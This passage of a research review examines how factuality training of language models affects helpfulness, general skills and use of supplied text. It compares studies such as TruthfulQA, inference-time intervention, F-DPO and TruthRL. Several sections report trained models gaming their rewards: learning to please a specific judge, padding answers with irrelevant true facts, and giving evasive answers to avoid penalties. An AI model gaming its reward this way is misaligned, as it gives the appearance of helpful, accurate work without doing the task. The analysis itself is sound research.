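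These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Forty claims from one biography are not, because a model that confuses two people with the same name may get most of the claims wrong. A test with 100 such biographies is therefore closer to 100 observations than to 4,000. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

Researchers who test many skills will also find some drops by chance. With 20 independent tests and no real change, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level is nearly two in three. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) addresses this by naming five comparisons before the test and using 99% intervals, which gives about 95% confidence in all five together. A single average isn't a safe alternative, because it can hide a large loss in one skill. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall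 score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't move, although two of them clearly shifted.

### Faults in helpfulness judgements

Helpfulness needs to be tested separately, because precision and detail can both rise while answers become less useful. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a model that improved on both measures, but a judge model rated its answers better than the starting model's only 37% of the time.

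Kaplan argues that a judge's biases mostly cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, because the judge treats both versions the same way. This works only if training doesn't change the feature the judge is biased about, and factuality training often changes answer length.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that language-model judges prefer longer answers more strongly than people do. Such a judge will exaggerate the loss of helpfulness if training makes answers shorter, and may hide a loss if training makes them longer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures this bias as the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 85% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a bias of 25 percentage points.

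*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* describes how to correct for answer length with a regression. But an answer may be shorter because it leaves out something the user needed, and the correction could then hide a real loss. It is safer to report results with and without the correction, and to check the answers against a rubric of essential content.

Judges also miss false claims. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), one judge labelled 44.7% of counterfactual sentences as factual, while another labelled 44.4% of factual sentences as counterfactual. A judge that accepts invented details as extra information will count their removal as a loss of helpfulness. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) classes such mistakes as errors rather than biases because they come from the judge's limited knowledge or reasoning. Correcting for length won't fix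 them. Researchers can check the claims first and give the results to the judge. They can also test the judge on pairs of answers that are identical except for one false claim.

Some judges favour an answer because it is shown first or second. Evaluators can correct for this by showing each pair in both orders and counting a tie if the verdict changes.

If the same model supplies the training reward and judges the final result, the trained model may appear more helpful only because it has learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for the reward and GPT-4o for the final comparison. Zhang and colleagues also used different models to grade answers in training and in testing.

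A different judge may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which one judge was confident and wrong. In 73 of those cases, the median verdict of three other judges was the same wrong answer. A panel of models therefore can't replace having people judge a sample of the answers.

Chen and colleagues did no human checks because of the cost, citing an estimate that it costs $4 to check the facts in one long response. At that price, checking 200 responses from each of the three models would cost $2,400.

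## Does training for factuality make answers less helpful?

Training for factuality can make answers less helpful, but it doesn't have to. In the most detailed experiment so far, researchers trained one model in seven ways. Every version was at least ten points more precise than the starting model, but a judge model preferred the new answers to the starting model's in only 37% to 54% of cases, depending largely on what the training rewarded. Some other studies report no loss of helpfulness, although not all of them could have detected one.

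### Truthful but uninformative answers

The conflict between factual accuracy and helpfulness is older than factuality training. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people get wrong because of a misconception. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. The benchmark therefore also records whether each answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

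Larger models were generally more informative and less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless. The largest version said you would have seven years of bad luck.

The most truthful model, a GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. The other 37% were true but uninformative. A person who took the same test scored 94% and 87% on these two measures. Changing GPT-3's prompt had a large effect on how often its answers were true but not on how often they were both true and informative, so the more truthful prompts mainly replaced false answers with uninformative ones.

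In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced a method with a setting, α, that trades factuality against helpfulness. The method changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while generating text, instead of retraining the model. For each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens, they trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's activations. They then picked the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers and, for each one, calculated the direction from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones. As the model generates text, the method pushes each chosen head's activations in that direction by α standard deviations.

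Raising α makes the model more truthful but also makes it reply "I have no comment" more often. Li and colleagues' main score, which multiplies the truthful and informative scores, therefore rises at first and then falls. They recommend a high α for users who are very worried about false answers and a lower one for users who also want help.

These are their results, in per cent. The last column divides the combined score by the truthful score.

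| Model | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Informative (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6 | 30.5 | 97 |
| LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned for truthfulness | 47.1 | 36.1 | 77 |
| LLaMA 7B, with the intervention | 49.1 | 43.5 | 89 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 | 32.5 | 99 |
| Alpaca, with the intervention | 66.6 | 65.1 | 98 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 | 51.5 | 93 |
| Vicuna, with the intervention | 88.6 | 74.0 | 84 |

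Alpaca became twice as truthful and stayed almost as informative, while Vicuna lost about nine points of informativeness. On LLaMA, fine-tuning and the intervention reached nearly the same truthfulness, but fine-tuning reduced informativeness far more. How much informativeness a model loses when it is made more truthful therefore depends on the method and the model.

The combined score, which multiplies the two averages, can overstate the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. In Lin and colleagues' results, 58% of GPT-3's answers were truthful and 63% were informative, which gives a combined score of 37%. Only 21% were both, so most of its informative answers were false.

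TruthfulQA also can't show whether factuality training makes long answers less useful. A one-sentence answer can count as fully informative, so a model could drop most of the detail from the biographies it writes without scoring lower.

### Training on the more accurate of two answers

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues were among the first to use preference optimisation to improve factual accuracy. They had seven-billion-parameter Llama models write ten short biographies of each person on a list and six answers to each medical question in a set. They scored every response for accuracy and paired it with every other response to the same prompt. They then used DPO to train the model to favour the higher-scoring response in each pair.

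They scored responses in two ways. The first was factual precision, checked against Wikipedia. The second used no outside evidence. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama answered it 20 times. The fraction of those answers that gave the most common response was used as Llama's confidence in the claim, and the response's score was the average confidence across its claims.

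These are the average numbers of claims in biographies of people whom the training had not covered:

| Model | Scoring in training | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | None (starting model) | 13.8 | 12.2 | 57% |
| Llama 1 | Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81% |
| Llama 1 | Model's confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78% |
| Llama 2 | None (starting model) | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70% |
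| Llama 2 | Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 90% |
| Llama 2 | Model's confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 85% |

When training scored claims against Wikipedia, Llama 1 and Llama 2 both made fewer false claims and more true ones, although the score didn't reward detail. Training on precision alone therefore doesn't always shorten answers. When training scored claims by the model's own confidence, Llama 1 made 23% fewer supported claims and Llama 2 made 7% fewer. A likely reason is that this score also penalizes true claims that the model is unsure of.

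The paper's headline result is a 58% lower error rate on biographies than Llama 2 Chat, Meta's conversational version of Llama 2. But this compares two different models, and Llama 2 Chat wrote more supported claims (19.0 compared with 17.1). Tian and colleagues also applied their method to Llama 2 Chat itself, which cut its error rate by about a third on biographies and 13% on medical questions and barely changed its number of supported claims. These smaller gains better indicate how the method affects a working chatbot.

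GPT-3.5 checked whether each medical claim was relevant to the question, but nobody compared the answers for overall helpfulness. GPT-4 rated the trained model as less conversational on 31 of 40 questions for Llama 1 and 21 of 32 for Llama 2, and one sample biography no longer presented events in chronological order. These changes might bother a user who wants to read about someone's life, but not one who only wants a date.

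Later researchers tried to protect helpfulness during training. A 2024 method called FLAME has separate rewards for factuality and for following instructions, according to *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026).

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before it answered, and measured precision, detail and helpfulness together.

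The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning. The model wrote ten responses to each of about 3,000 prompts, and they trained it to imitate the most precise response to each. They then continued training in one of two ways, using about 4,000 other prompts.

One continuation used DPO. The model again wrote ten responses per prompt, and the researchers chose the pair with the largest difference in precision. The two responses had to be within about 10% of each other in length, so that the model wouldn't just learn to be brief.

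The other was online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new responses as it trains. It wrote four responses to each prompt, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The score was

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR

where T is the number of claims in the response and F the number that web searches support. R is 1 if a judge prefers the response to the starting model's and 0 if it doesn't. λ sets the weight of detail and μ the weight of relevance and general quality. A response in the wrong format scores −1.

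If 30 of a response's 39 claims are supported, its precision term is 30/40, or 0.75. If μ is 0.1, winning the judge's comparison counts as much as a ten-point gain in precision. Doubling the number of supported claims at the same precision adds about 0.007 to the detail term if λ is 0.01, and about 0.07 if λ is 0.1.

These are averages over six sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

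| Version | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Fine-tuning raised precision by 10.9 points and cut the number of supported claims by a quarter, but GPT-4o rated the answers about as highly as before. DPO raised precision by 22.8 points, and its answers contained slightly more supported claims than the starting model's, but GPT-4o rated them clearly lower.

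Online reinforcement learning did best on all three measures, with 23.1 points more precision and 23% more supported claims than the starting model. Chen and colleagues then varied the weights in the reward:

| λ (detail) | μ (relevance) | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
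| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision, 74.5%, also had the lowest win rate. It had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

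Adding the relevance term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. Because the model, prompts and final judge stayed the same, this is the strongest evidence that a loss of helpfulness comes from the reward rather than from factuality itself. With relevance still in the reward, weighting detail more heavily lowered the win rate to 45.7%.

In Chen and colleagues' main model, λ is 0, so the reward has no separate term for detail. The model's answers may have stayed detailed partly because of the 1 in F/(T + 1). The researchers added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalises very short answers. A response with one claim, if true, scores 0.5, while a response with 50 claims, all true, scores 0.98.

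### What the 54.4% win rate leaves open

An average win rate above 50% suggests that training did no harm, but the average depends heavily on two of the six sets. The trained model won 65.2% of comparisons on LongFact and 59.8% on biographies, but averaged only 50.4% on the other four sets. One of those four is AlpacaFact, which has 241 instructions written by real users. The model also won 50.4% of comparisons there, with a margin of error of about six points, so the result is compatible with a small gain or a small loss.

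The experiment also lacks a control trained on relevance alone. Part of the reward came from a judge preferring the model's answers to the starting model's, so the win rate was likely to improve somewhat regardless of any change in factuality. If training on relevance alone had produced a win rate of 65%, adding factuality would have lowered it by about ten points, whereas if it had produced 54%, adding factuality would not have lowered it at all.

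GPT-4o's preferences also seem to depend little on accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared two existing reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length before answering. QwQ 32B was 13 points less precise than Qwen 2.5 32B, but GPT-4o preferred its answers 68% of the time. DeepSeek R1 was ten points less precise than DeepSeek V3 and made fewer supported claims, but GPT-4o still preferred its answers 55% of the time. The reasoning models may write better in other ways, but they would probably have won less often if GPT-4o had detected every false claim.

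The results were similar on Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult prompts, where training raised precision from 22% to 55% and supported claims from 8 to 20 per answer. GPT-4o, as the judge, still chose the starting model's answers slightly more than half the time. Someone acting on the answers would probably have preferred the trained model's, so win rates like these may overstate how much factuality training reduces helpfulness.

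The judge has to weigh differences like those in a published pair of answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The starting model's answer is full of specific details, many of them false, such as the claim that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine worked there as a psychiatrist. The trained model's answer leaves out such inventions, but it gives the hospital's address twice and is padded with general remarks about the hospital's importance. A reader who doesn't know which details are false could easily find the first answer more helpful.

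### A study that reports almost no cost

Chaduvula and colleagues used a method called F-DPO to train seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and report that helpfulness improved or stayed the same in nearly every case. F-DPO corrects for the fact that people and judge models sometimes prefer a confident falsehood when they label ordinary preference data. For example, an annotator comparing answers about the capital of Australia may choose an elegant sentence about Sydney over the single word "Canberra".

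The team had GPT-4o-mini label each response in an existing preference dataset as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred response was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual, they swapped the two. They also had a language model insert errors into correct responses to create more false ones. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 contained one factual and one hallucinated response.

F-DPO gives these 20,000 pairs extra weight. If m is the difference that ordinary DPO tries to increase, meaning how much training has raised the log-probability of the better response relative to the worse one, the quantity to minimise becomes

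−log σ( β(m − λ) )

For all other pairs, λ is zero and the method is the same as ordinary DPO. This λ is unrelated to the one in Chen and colleagues' reward. In ordinary DPO, a pair has less and less influence once the model favours the better response. Where λ isn't zero, Chaduvula and colleagues set it at 100, so a pair keeps nearly its full influence until m gets close to 100.

GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers from 0 to 10 for factuality and, separately, for helpfulness. The researchers used held-out prompts from their own dataset and AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied user instructions. These are the changes from the starting model:

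| Model | Own prompts: factuality | Own prompts: helpfulness | AlpacaEval: factuality | AlpacaEval: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | +1.04 | +0.53 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.26 | +0.15 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3 8B | +2.64 | +2.31 | −0.15 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.60 | +1.93 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Qwen2 7B | +0.65 | +0.80 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.20 | +0.44 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
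| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.79 | +1.50 | +0.16 | +0.30 |

On the researchers' own prompts, helpfulness rose for all seven models, by 1.09 points on average. Ordinary DPO on the same kind of data, which serves as a control, raised it by 0.43, so about 60% of the gain came with the factuality changes. This suggests that the changes did not make answers less helpful.

The AlpacaEval results can't confirm this, because factuality hardly improved there, with an average change of 0.01 points across the seven models. If training doesn't make answers more factual on a set of prompts, stable helpfulness on those prompts doesn't show that factuality can improve without reducing helpfulness. Little improvement was possible, since GPT-4o-mini had already scored six of the seven starting models above 8 for factuality. Many of the prompts also aren't about facts. FLAME's researchers judged only 241 of the same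 805 instructions to be fact-seeking, and those make up AlpacaFact.

After training, Qwen3 8B became more factual and more helpful on Chaduvula and colleagues' own prompts, but slightly less factual and less helpful on AlpacaEval. They describe the result as a local trade-off, in which a large drop in hallucination came with a small loss of helpfulness. Because the drop and the loss occurred on different prompts, the result looks more like training that suited one set of prompts and not the other.

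The starting scores support this reading. GPT-4o-mini rated 49% of the untrained Qwen3 8B's answers as inadequate on the researchers' own prompts but only 4% on AlpacaEval. A gap that large probably reflects the style or format of the prompts more than the model's knowledge. Training on 45,000 similar examples could have fixed such a problem and raised both scores without making the model more reliable elsewhere.

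### What the F-DPO judge could detect

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the trained models could have learned its mistakes and scored well for repeating them. It also had no search results or reference answers when scoring, so it could catch only the false claims it recognised. Chaduvula and colleagues compared its factuality scores with human ratings on a sample of outputs and found a correlation of 0.8. This is good evidence that GPT-4o-mini can distinguish clearly bad answers from good ones, but the researchers report no such comparison for helpfulness.

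The judge scored one answer at a time for helpfulness, under instructions not to be overly harsh and to reward partly helpful answers. This method would detect an answer that was off topic or badly incomplete. It would be less likely to detect that training had removed three useful details, because the judge didn't compare the answer with the earlier version. On AlpacaEval, six of the seven starting models scored between 8.1 and 8.5 for helpfulness, so small differences would be hard to see.

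GPT-4o-mini labelled the training data, and its instructions also covered more than accuracy: it was told to mark a response as hallucinated if it was vague, incomplete or missing critical facts. The responses it labelled as factual were therefore probably more complete as well, and training on them could make a model more helpful. This may be a good way to train a model, but the result doesn't show that training for accuracy alone doesn't make answers less helpful.

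In one example, a user asked for a guide to breaking a government agency's encryption. The ordinary DPO model complied, and GPT-4o-mini rated its answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted illegal actions. The F-DPO model refused and received a 9. Some of the rise in factuality scores may therefore come from refusals.

The study's TruthfulQA results are also inconclusive. Qwen2.5 14B chose the single correct answer on 58.5% of questions, up from 50%, but a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model's own answers have become less informative. The answers it wrote itself resembled the reference answers slightly less than before, which Chaduvula and colleagues attribute to shorter, more cautious responses.

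### Letting the user set the level

If a more accurate answer has to be less detailed, the user could choose how much detail to give up. Gong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to give biographical information at a confidence level specified in the instruction, such as 80% or 100%.

They made the training examples by trimming the model's own biographies of 500 people. For each of ten levels from 10% to 100%, they removed the least confident claims until Wikipedia supported at least that share of the rest. They left a biography unchanged if it already met the level, and made no example if no amount of deletion was enough. The training data therefore described the same person at several levels.

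They tested the trained model on 183 other people. The table shows the percentage of biographies that met the level the user had asked for:

| Version | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no instruction | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Starting model, with the instruction | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Trained model, with the instruction | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

The instruction did nothing useful without training. After training, about 43 of 183 biographies (23.6%) at the strictest setting contained only claims that Wikipedia supports. Some of the unsupported claims in the other 140 may be true but missing from Wikipedia.

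The trained model met the 100% level more often than the 90% level. A biography in which every claim is supported also meets the lower levels, so a user who wants at least 90% of the claims to be right would do better to ask for 100%. Stricter requests produced more factual biographies on average, but the requested level doesn't reliably predict how factual a particular biography will be.

The trained model had a small advantage over the starting model at equal factuality, and this was clearest at high factuality levels. At about 90% factuality, for example, its biographies included more claims than the starting model's. It still had to make fewer claims to be more accurate. Nobody judged whether the shorter biographies were more or less helpful, and a biography can meet the 100% level with very few claims.

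### Why the studies disagree

Differences in the reward explain much of the disagreement. Gong and colleagues' training examples only remove claims, so their model learns to be accurate by saying less. In Tian and colleagues' method, the model writes the preferred response in full, and that response can contain true claims that the other response lacks. Chen and colleagues' online method goes further by letting the model find new ways to answer during training, while the relevance term discourages it from adding unrelated facts.

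In Chen and colleagues' experiments, DPO on precision alone had a win rate of 37.8%. Online reinforcement learning, also on precision alone, reached 43.5%, and adding relevance to the reward raised that to 54.4%. As a rough estimate, a third of the 16.6-point difference came with the change of training method and two thirds with the change of reward.

Answer length also matters, though judges' tendency to like long answers doesn't fully explain why. When Chen and colleagues matched the lengths of their DPO pairs, the win rate still fell to 37.8%. With the heaviest weight on detail, their model made about 61 claims per answer, compared with 46 for the starting model, and still lost more comparisons than it won. Longer answers leave more room for padding. Tian and colleagues' models wrote short paragraphs with fewer than 30 claims, which may be one reason their method seemed to have almost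 no side effects.

The results also depend on how each study measured helpfulness. When GPT-4o compares two answers directly, even a slight preference counts as a full win or loss, so a small decline in quality can lower the win rate a lot. The same decline may barely change an average of separate scores, which is what Chaduvula and colleagues used. A 37.8% win rate and a change of 0.02 points therefore don't necessarily contradict each other. Having both judges score both sets of trained models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the judging, but neither study did this.

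Model size is the hardest factor to assess, because no training run in these studies used a model with more than 14 billion parameters. Chaduvula and colleagues included several sizes, but on their own prompts the gains in helpfulness followed the models' starting scores more closely than their size. The three models that started below 6 gained between 1.5 and 2.3 points, and the four that started higher gained less than one. Much larger chatbots start with better answers, so training may improve their helpfulness less and reduce it more. They also have more factual knowledge, so they could replace a false claim with a true one where a small model can only leave it out.

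## Factuality training and general skill, in both directions

A loss of skill in mathematics or coding is easier to measure than a loss of helpfulness, because a program can check most of the answers. In two experiments with reinforcement learning, models gave far fewer false answers after factuality training and did about as well as before on such tests. Researchers have found clearer declines after such training in how well a model follows a document that contradicts its memory and in how reliably it refuses harmful requests. There is also good evidence that training for other skills can harm factuality. When developers reward a model only for solving mathematics problems, it becomes less willing to say that a question has no answer.

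### An all-or-nothing reward

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two open reasoning models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 4B, with a reward of 1 if a checker found no factual error in the response and 0 otherwise. A biography with one wrong date therefore gets the same reward as one that is wrong throughout.

The prompts came from real conversations with OpenAI's models, and the researchers used Google to collect up to ten web pages for each. During training, the model writes eight responses to a prompt. For each response, a search program picks the eight most relevant excerpts from those pages, and a larger model, Qwen3 32B, checks whether the response contradicts them. Neither an omission nor a claim that the excerpts don't mention counts as an error.

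Training then compares the eight rewards. If r is the reward for one response, its weight in training is

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of the eight responses pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing response gets a weight of +1.73 and becomes more likely, while each failing one gets −0.58 and becomes less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

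An empty or evasive response contradicts nothing, so it gets full marks. To stop the model from drifting towards such responses, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(model, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. A right answer and "I don't know" both earn 1, so replacing a wrong answer with an abstention gains a point, while replacing a right answer gains nothing and adds to the penalty. In one test with β at 0.001, the penalty was too weak and the model wrote short, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The main run with Qwen3 8B used 0.001 without this problem, so the safe value seems to depend on the model.

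On short questions, Qwen3 8B gave wrong answers 60.6% of the time before training and 27.6% after. In long answers, the share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Qwen3 4B improved by similar amounts. The paper's abstract gives the reductions in wrong answers on the two sets of short questions as 44.4% and 21.7%, but these are percentage points, and the relative reductions were 62% and 43%.

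Chen, Asai and colleagues also ran ten tests of what they call utility. For two of them, they reused the short questions from PopQA and GPQA but told the model to give its best guess instead of abstaining.

| Test | What it covers | Qwen3 8B, start | Change | Qwen3 4B, start | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended requests, scored by a judge model | 54.7 | −0.8 | 41.7 | +1.3 |
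| Arena-Hard | Harder open-ended requests, scored by a judge model | 18.7 | −0.8 | 12.6 | −0.1 |
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check | 87.2 | −2.0 | 86.1 | −1.4 |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 20.2 | +0.4 | 16.4 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 48.2 | +0.6 | 44.2 | −1.6 |
| BBH | Reasoning | 62.4 | +4.0 | 60.9 | −2.4 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 92.8 | +0.6 | 91.1 | −0.4 |
| Minerva | Advanced quantitative problems | 80.7 | +1.6 | 82.8 | +1.0 |
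| HumanEval | Coding | 83.5 | +2.6 | 85.5 | −0.9 |
| MBPP | Coding | 67.4 | +0.2 | 65.7 | −0.7 |
| Average | | 61.6 | +0.6 | 58.7 | −0.5 |

The larger model improved on seven tests and the smaller one got worse on seven. The biggest changes are on BBH, where the two models' scores moved in opposite directions, which suggests chance more than an effect of training. IFEval is the only test on which both models lost more than a point. It has 500 prompts, so each score has a margin of error of about three points, and these drops could also be chance.

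When Qwen3 8B had to guess, it was as accurate as before in the PopQA and GPQA rows, which shows that training hadn't removed its ability to answer the questions it now declined. When it was free to abstain, it gave fewer right answers, and the published figures imply a drop from about 20.4% to 18.0% on PopQA and from 48.8% to 44.1% on GPQA. For each right answer lost, it gave about 18 fewer wrong answers on PopQA but only about five fewer on GPQA.

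Its biographies also became much shorter, averaging 13.6 claims instead of 30.0. The number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims that disappeared were false or unsupported.

### The same models under other rewards

The team trained both models in four other ways, which helps separate the effect of factuality from the effect of further training. These were supervised fine-tuning on the most factual of eight responses, DPO on pairs that differed in factuality, and reinforcement learning with each of two other rewards. One reward was a judge model's rating of overall quality, and the other was the share of claims supported by evidence, calculated with VeriScore.

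The table shows changes from the starting model, in points. "Skill" is the average change over IFEval, BBH, GSM8K, Minerva, HumanEval and MBPP. It excludes the tests of factual knowledge and the two tests that use a judge for open-ended answers.

| Training | 8B: wrong short answers | 8B: skill | 4B: wrong short answers | 4B: skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
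| DPO | −3.4 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Reward for overall quality | −2.2 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −3.1 |
| Reward for share of supported claims | −18.3 | −0.4 | −6.5 | −0.5 |
| All-or-nothing reward | −33.0 | +1.2 | −26.8 | −0.8 |

The largest skill losses came from training with the reward for overall quality, which includes no separate check of the facts. If factuality and skill competed for the same capacity, the models with the largest factuality gains should have lost the most skill instead. The overall-quality run is the closest thing here to a control, and it suggests that reinforcement learning on these prompts can lower skill by two or three points even without a factuality reward.

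The reward for supported claims made Qwen3 8B much less helpful but hardly changed its mathematics and coding. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 because it had learned to write general statements that were safe and true. This matches what Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found when they rewarded precision without relevance.

Chen, Asai and colleagues suggest that reasoning and coding held up because the training prompts included little of either, and because those tasks depend less on recalling facts. This is plausible, but their procedure also made losses less likely to appear. They stopped training if a saved version of the model had dropped by more than 10% on any utility test, then reported results on the same tests. A loss still appeared on AlpacaEval. A developer who trained for longer, or who cared about a skill outside the ten tests, might see a larger loss.

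### Scoring abstentions between right and wrong

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which is the net score applied to one question at a time. Zhang and colleagues later compared this method with a confidence threshold.

Training again compares several responses to the same question, so it encourages an abstention, which earns 0, when the group's average reward is negative. This happens when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. For example, one right answer, one abstention and two wrong answers average −0.25, so abstaining becomes more likely. Three right answers and one abstention average 0.75, so abstaining becomes less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to answer those it usually gets right.

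The team trained on one set of questions, CRAG, and tested on that set and three others. These are the averages over all four, in per cent, when the models worked without documents:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Qwen2.5 7B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.1 | 53.1 | 22.7 | 61.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reference answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 21.3 | 78.7 |
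| Reinforcement learning, −1 for anything but a right answer | 36.7 | 63.3 | 28.6 | 70.6 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 |

TruthRL removed most of the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 1.1 points for Llama and 4.1 for Qwen. When the models also received retrieved documents, Llama's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.4% and its wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%.

On GSM8K, the only test outside factual questions, accuracy went from 83.0% to 84.6%, a change small enough to be chance, and the model declined just 2.7% of the problems. There is therefore little sign that the training hurt its mathematics, but this test doesn't measure coding or following instructions. Wei, Yang and colleagues also trained models with up to 70 billion parameters, far larger than those in most factuality experiments. The 70-billion-parameter Llama gave 21.0% wrong answers instead of 28.6%, with its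 accuracy steady at about 51%, but the GSM8K comparison didn't include it.

Two other methods the team tried greatly reduced accuracy on GSM8K. R-Tuning finds the training questions that a model gets wrong in all 256 attempts, changes their reference answers to "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the result. A model trained this way declined 91.3% of the mathematics problems and solved 2.4%. It may still have been able to solve many of the others, but the team didn't ask it for a best guess. Supervised fine-tuning on the original reference answers left accuracy at 16.3%, probably because the model had learned to answer at once instead of working through the problem. Fine-tuning on the model's own reasoning, with "I don't know" for questions it couldn't answer, kept accuracy at 79.5%.

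The choice of grader can also ruin the training. When a simple matching rule replaced the language model that graded answers, the trained model declined to answer almost every question on CRAG. Its net score was −3.6 with 3.6% wrong answers, so it gave almost no right ones. The rule probably rejected right answers that were worded unexpectedly, which would have made abstaining the safest choice even when the model could have answered correctly.

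### Documents that contradict the model's memory

A model that relies more on what it learned in training may rely less on what the user gives it. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, tested this on Llama 2 chat models with methods that change a model's computation as it generates text, without retraining it. The methods included Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention and TruthX, which edit the model's internal activations, and DoLa and ICD, which adjust the probabilities of the next token.

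The researchers gave the models false statements and asked questions whose answers depended on them. In one case, the false statements were that Stan Lee created the wrestling show *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the United States is German. The researchers then asked for the official language of the country where the spouse of the show's creator is a citizen. Stan Lee's wife is an American citizen, so a model that follows the false statements answers "German".

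The table compares the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on this test, given ten worked examples in the prompt, to its accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions.

| Method | TruthfulQA | Following the supplied text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 81.3 |
| DoLa | 32.9 | 66.5 |
| ICD | 46.3 | 64.9 |
| Inference-time intervention | 37.0 | 67.5 |
| TruthX | 54.2 | 32.7 |

TruthX raised factual accuracy the most and reduced use of the text the most. But DoLa and the inference-time intervention also lost about 14 points on the text test without any gain on this measure of factuality, so factual improvement can't fully explain the loss. At 13 billion parameters, every method also scored lower than the unaltered model, at between 67.1 and 74.2 compared with 86.1.

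To explain this, Bi and colleagues examined the probabilities the models gave to each answer. All the methods made the remembered answer more likely and the answer in the text less likely. The two methods that edit activations also reduced how much reading the text changed the model's internal representation of the new fact.

Some answers that fail this test would be useful in other settings. One altered model replied that the official language of the US isn't German, which would help someone who had pasted in a faulty document. The same behavior would be a serious fault if a lawyer wanted to know what an unusual contract says. A fairer test for general use would score whether the model both reports the text correctly and points out any conflict with known facts.

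It is unclear whether factuality training has the same effect. TruthRL made Llama better at answering from retrieved documents, which is encouraging, but that result doesn't separate out documents that contradict the model's memory. The ten utility tests in *Train for Truth* include no such documents.

### Weaker refusals

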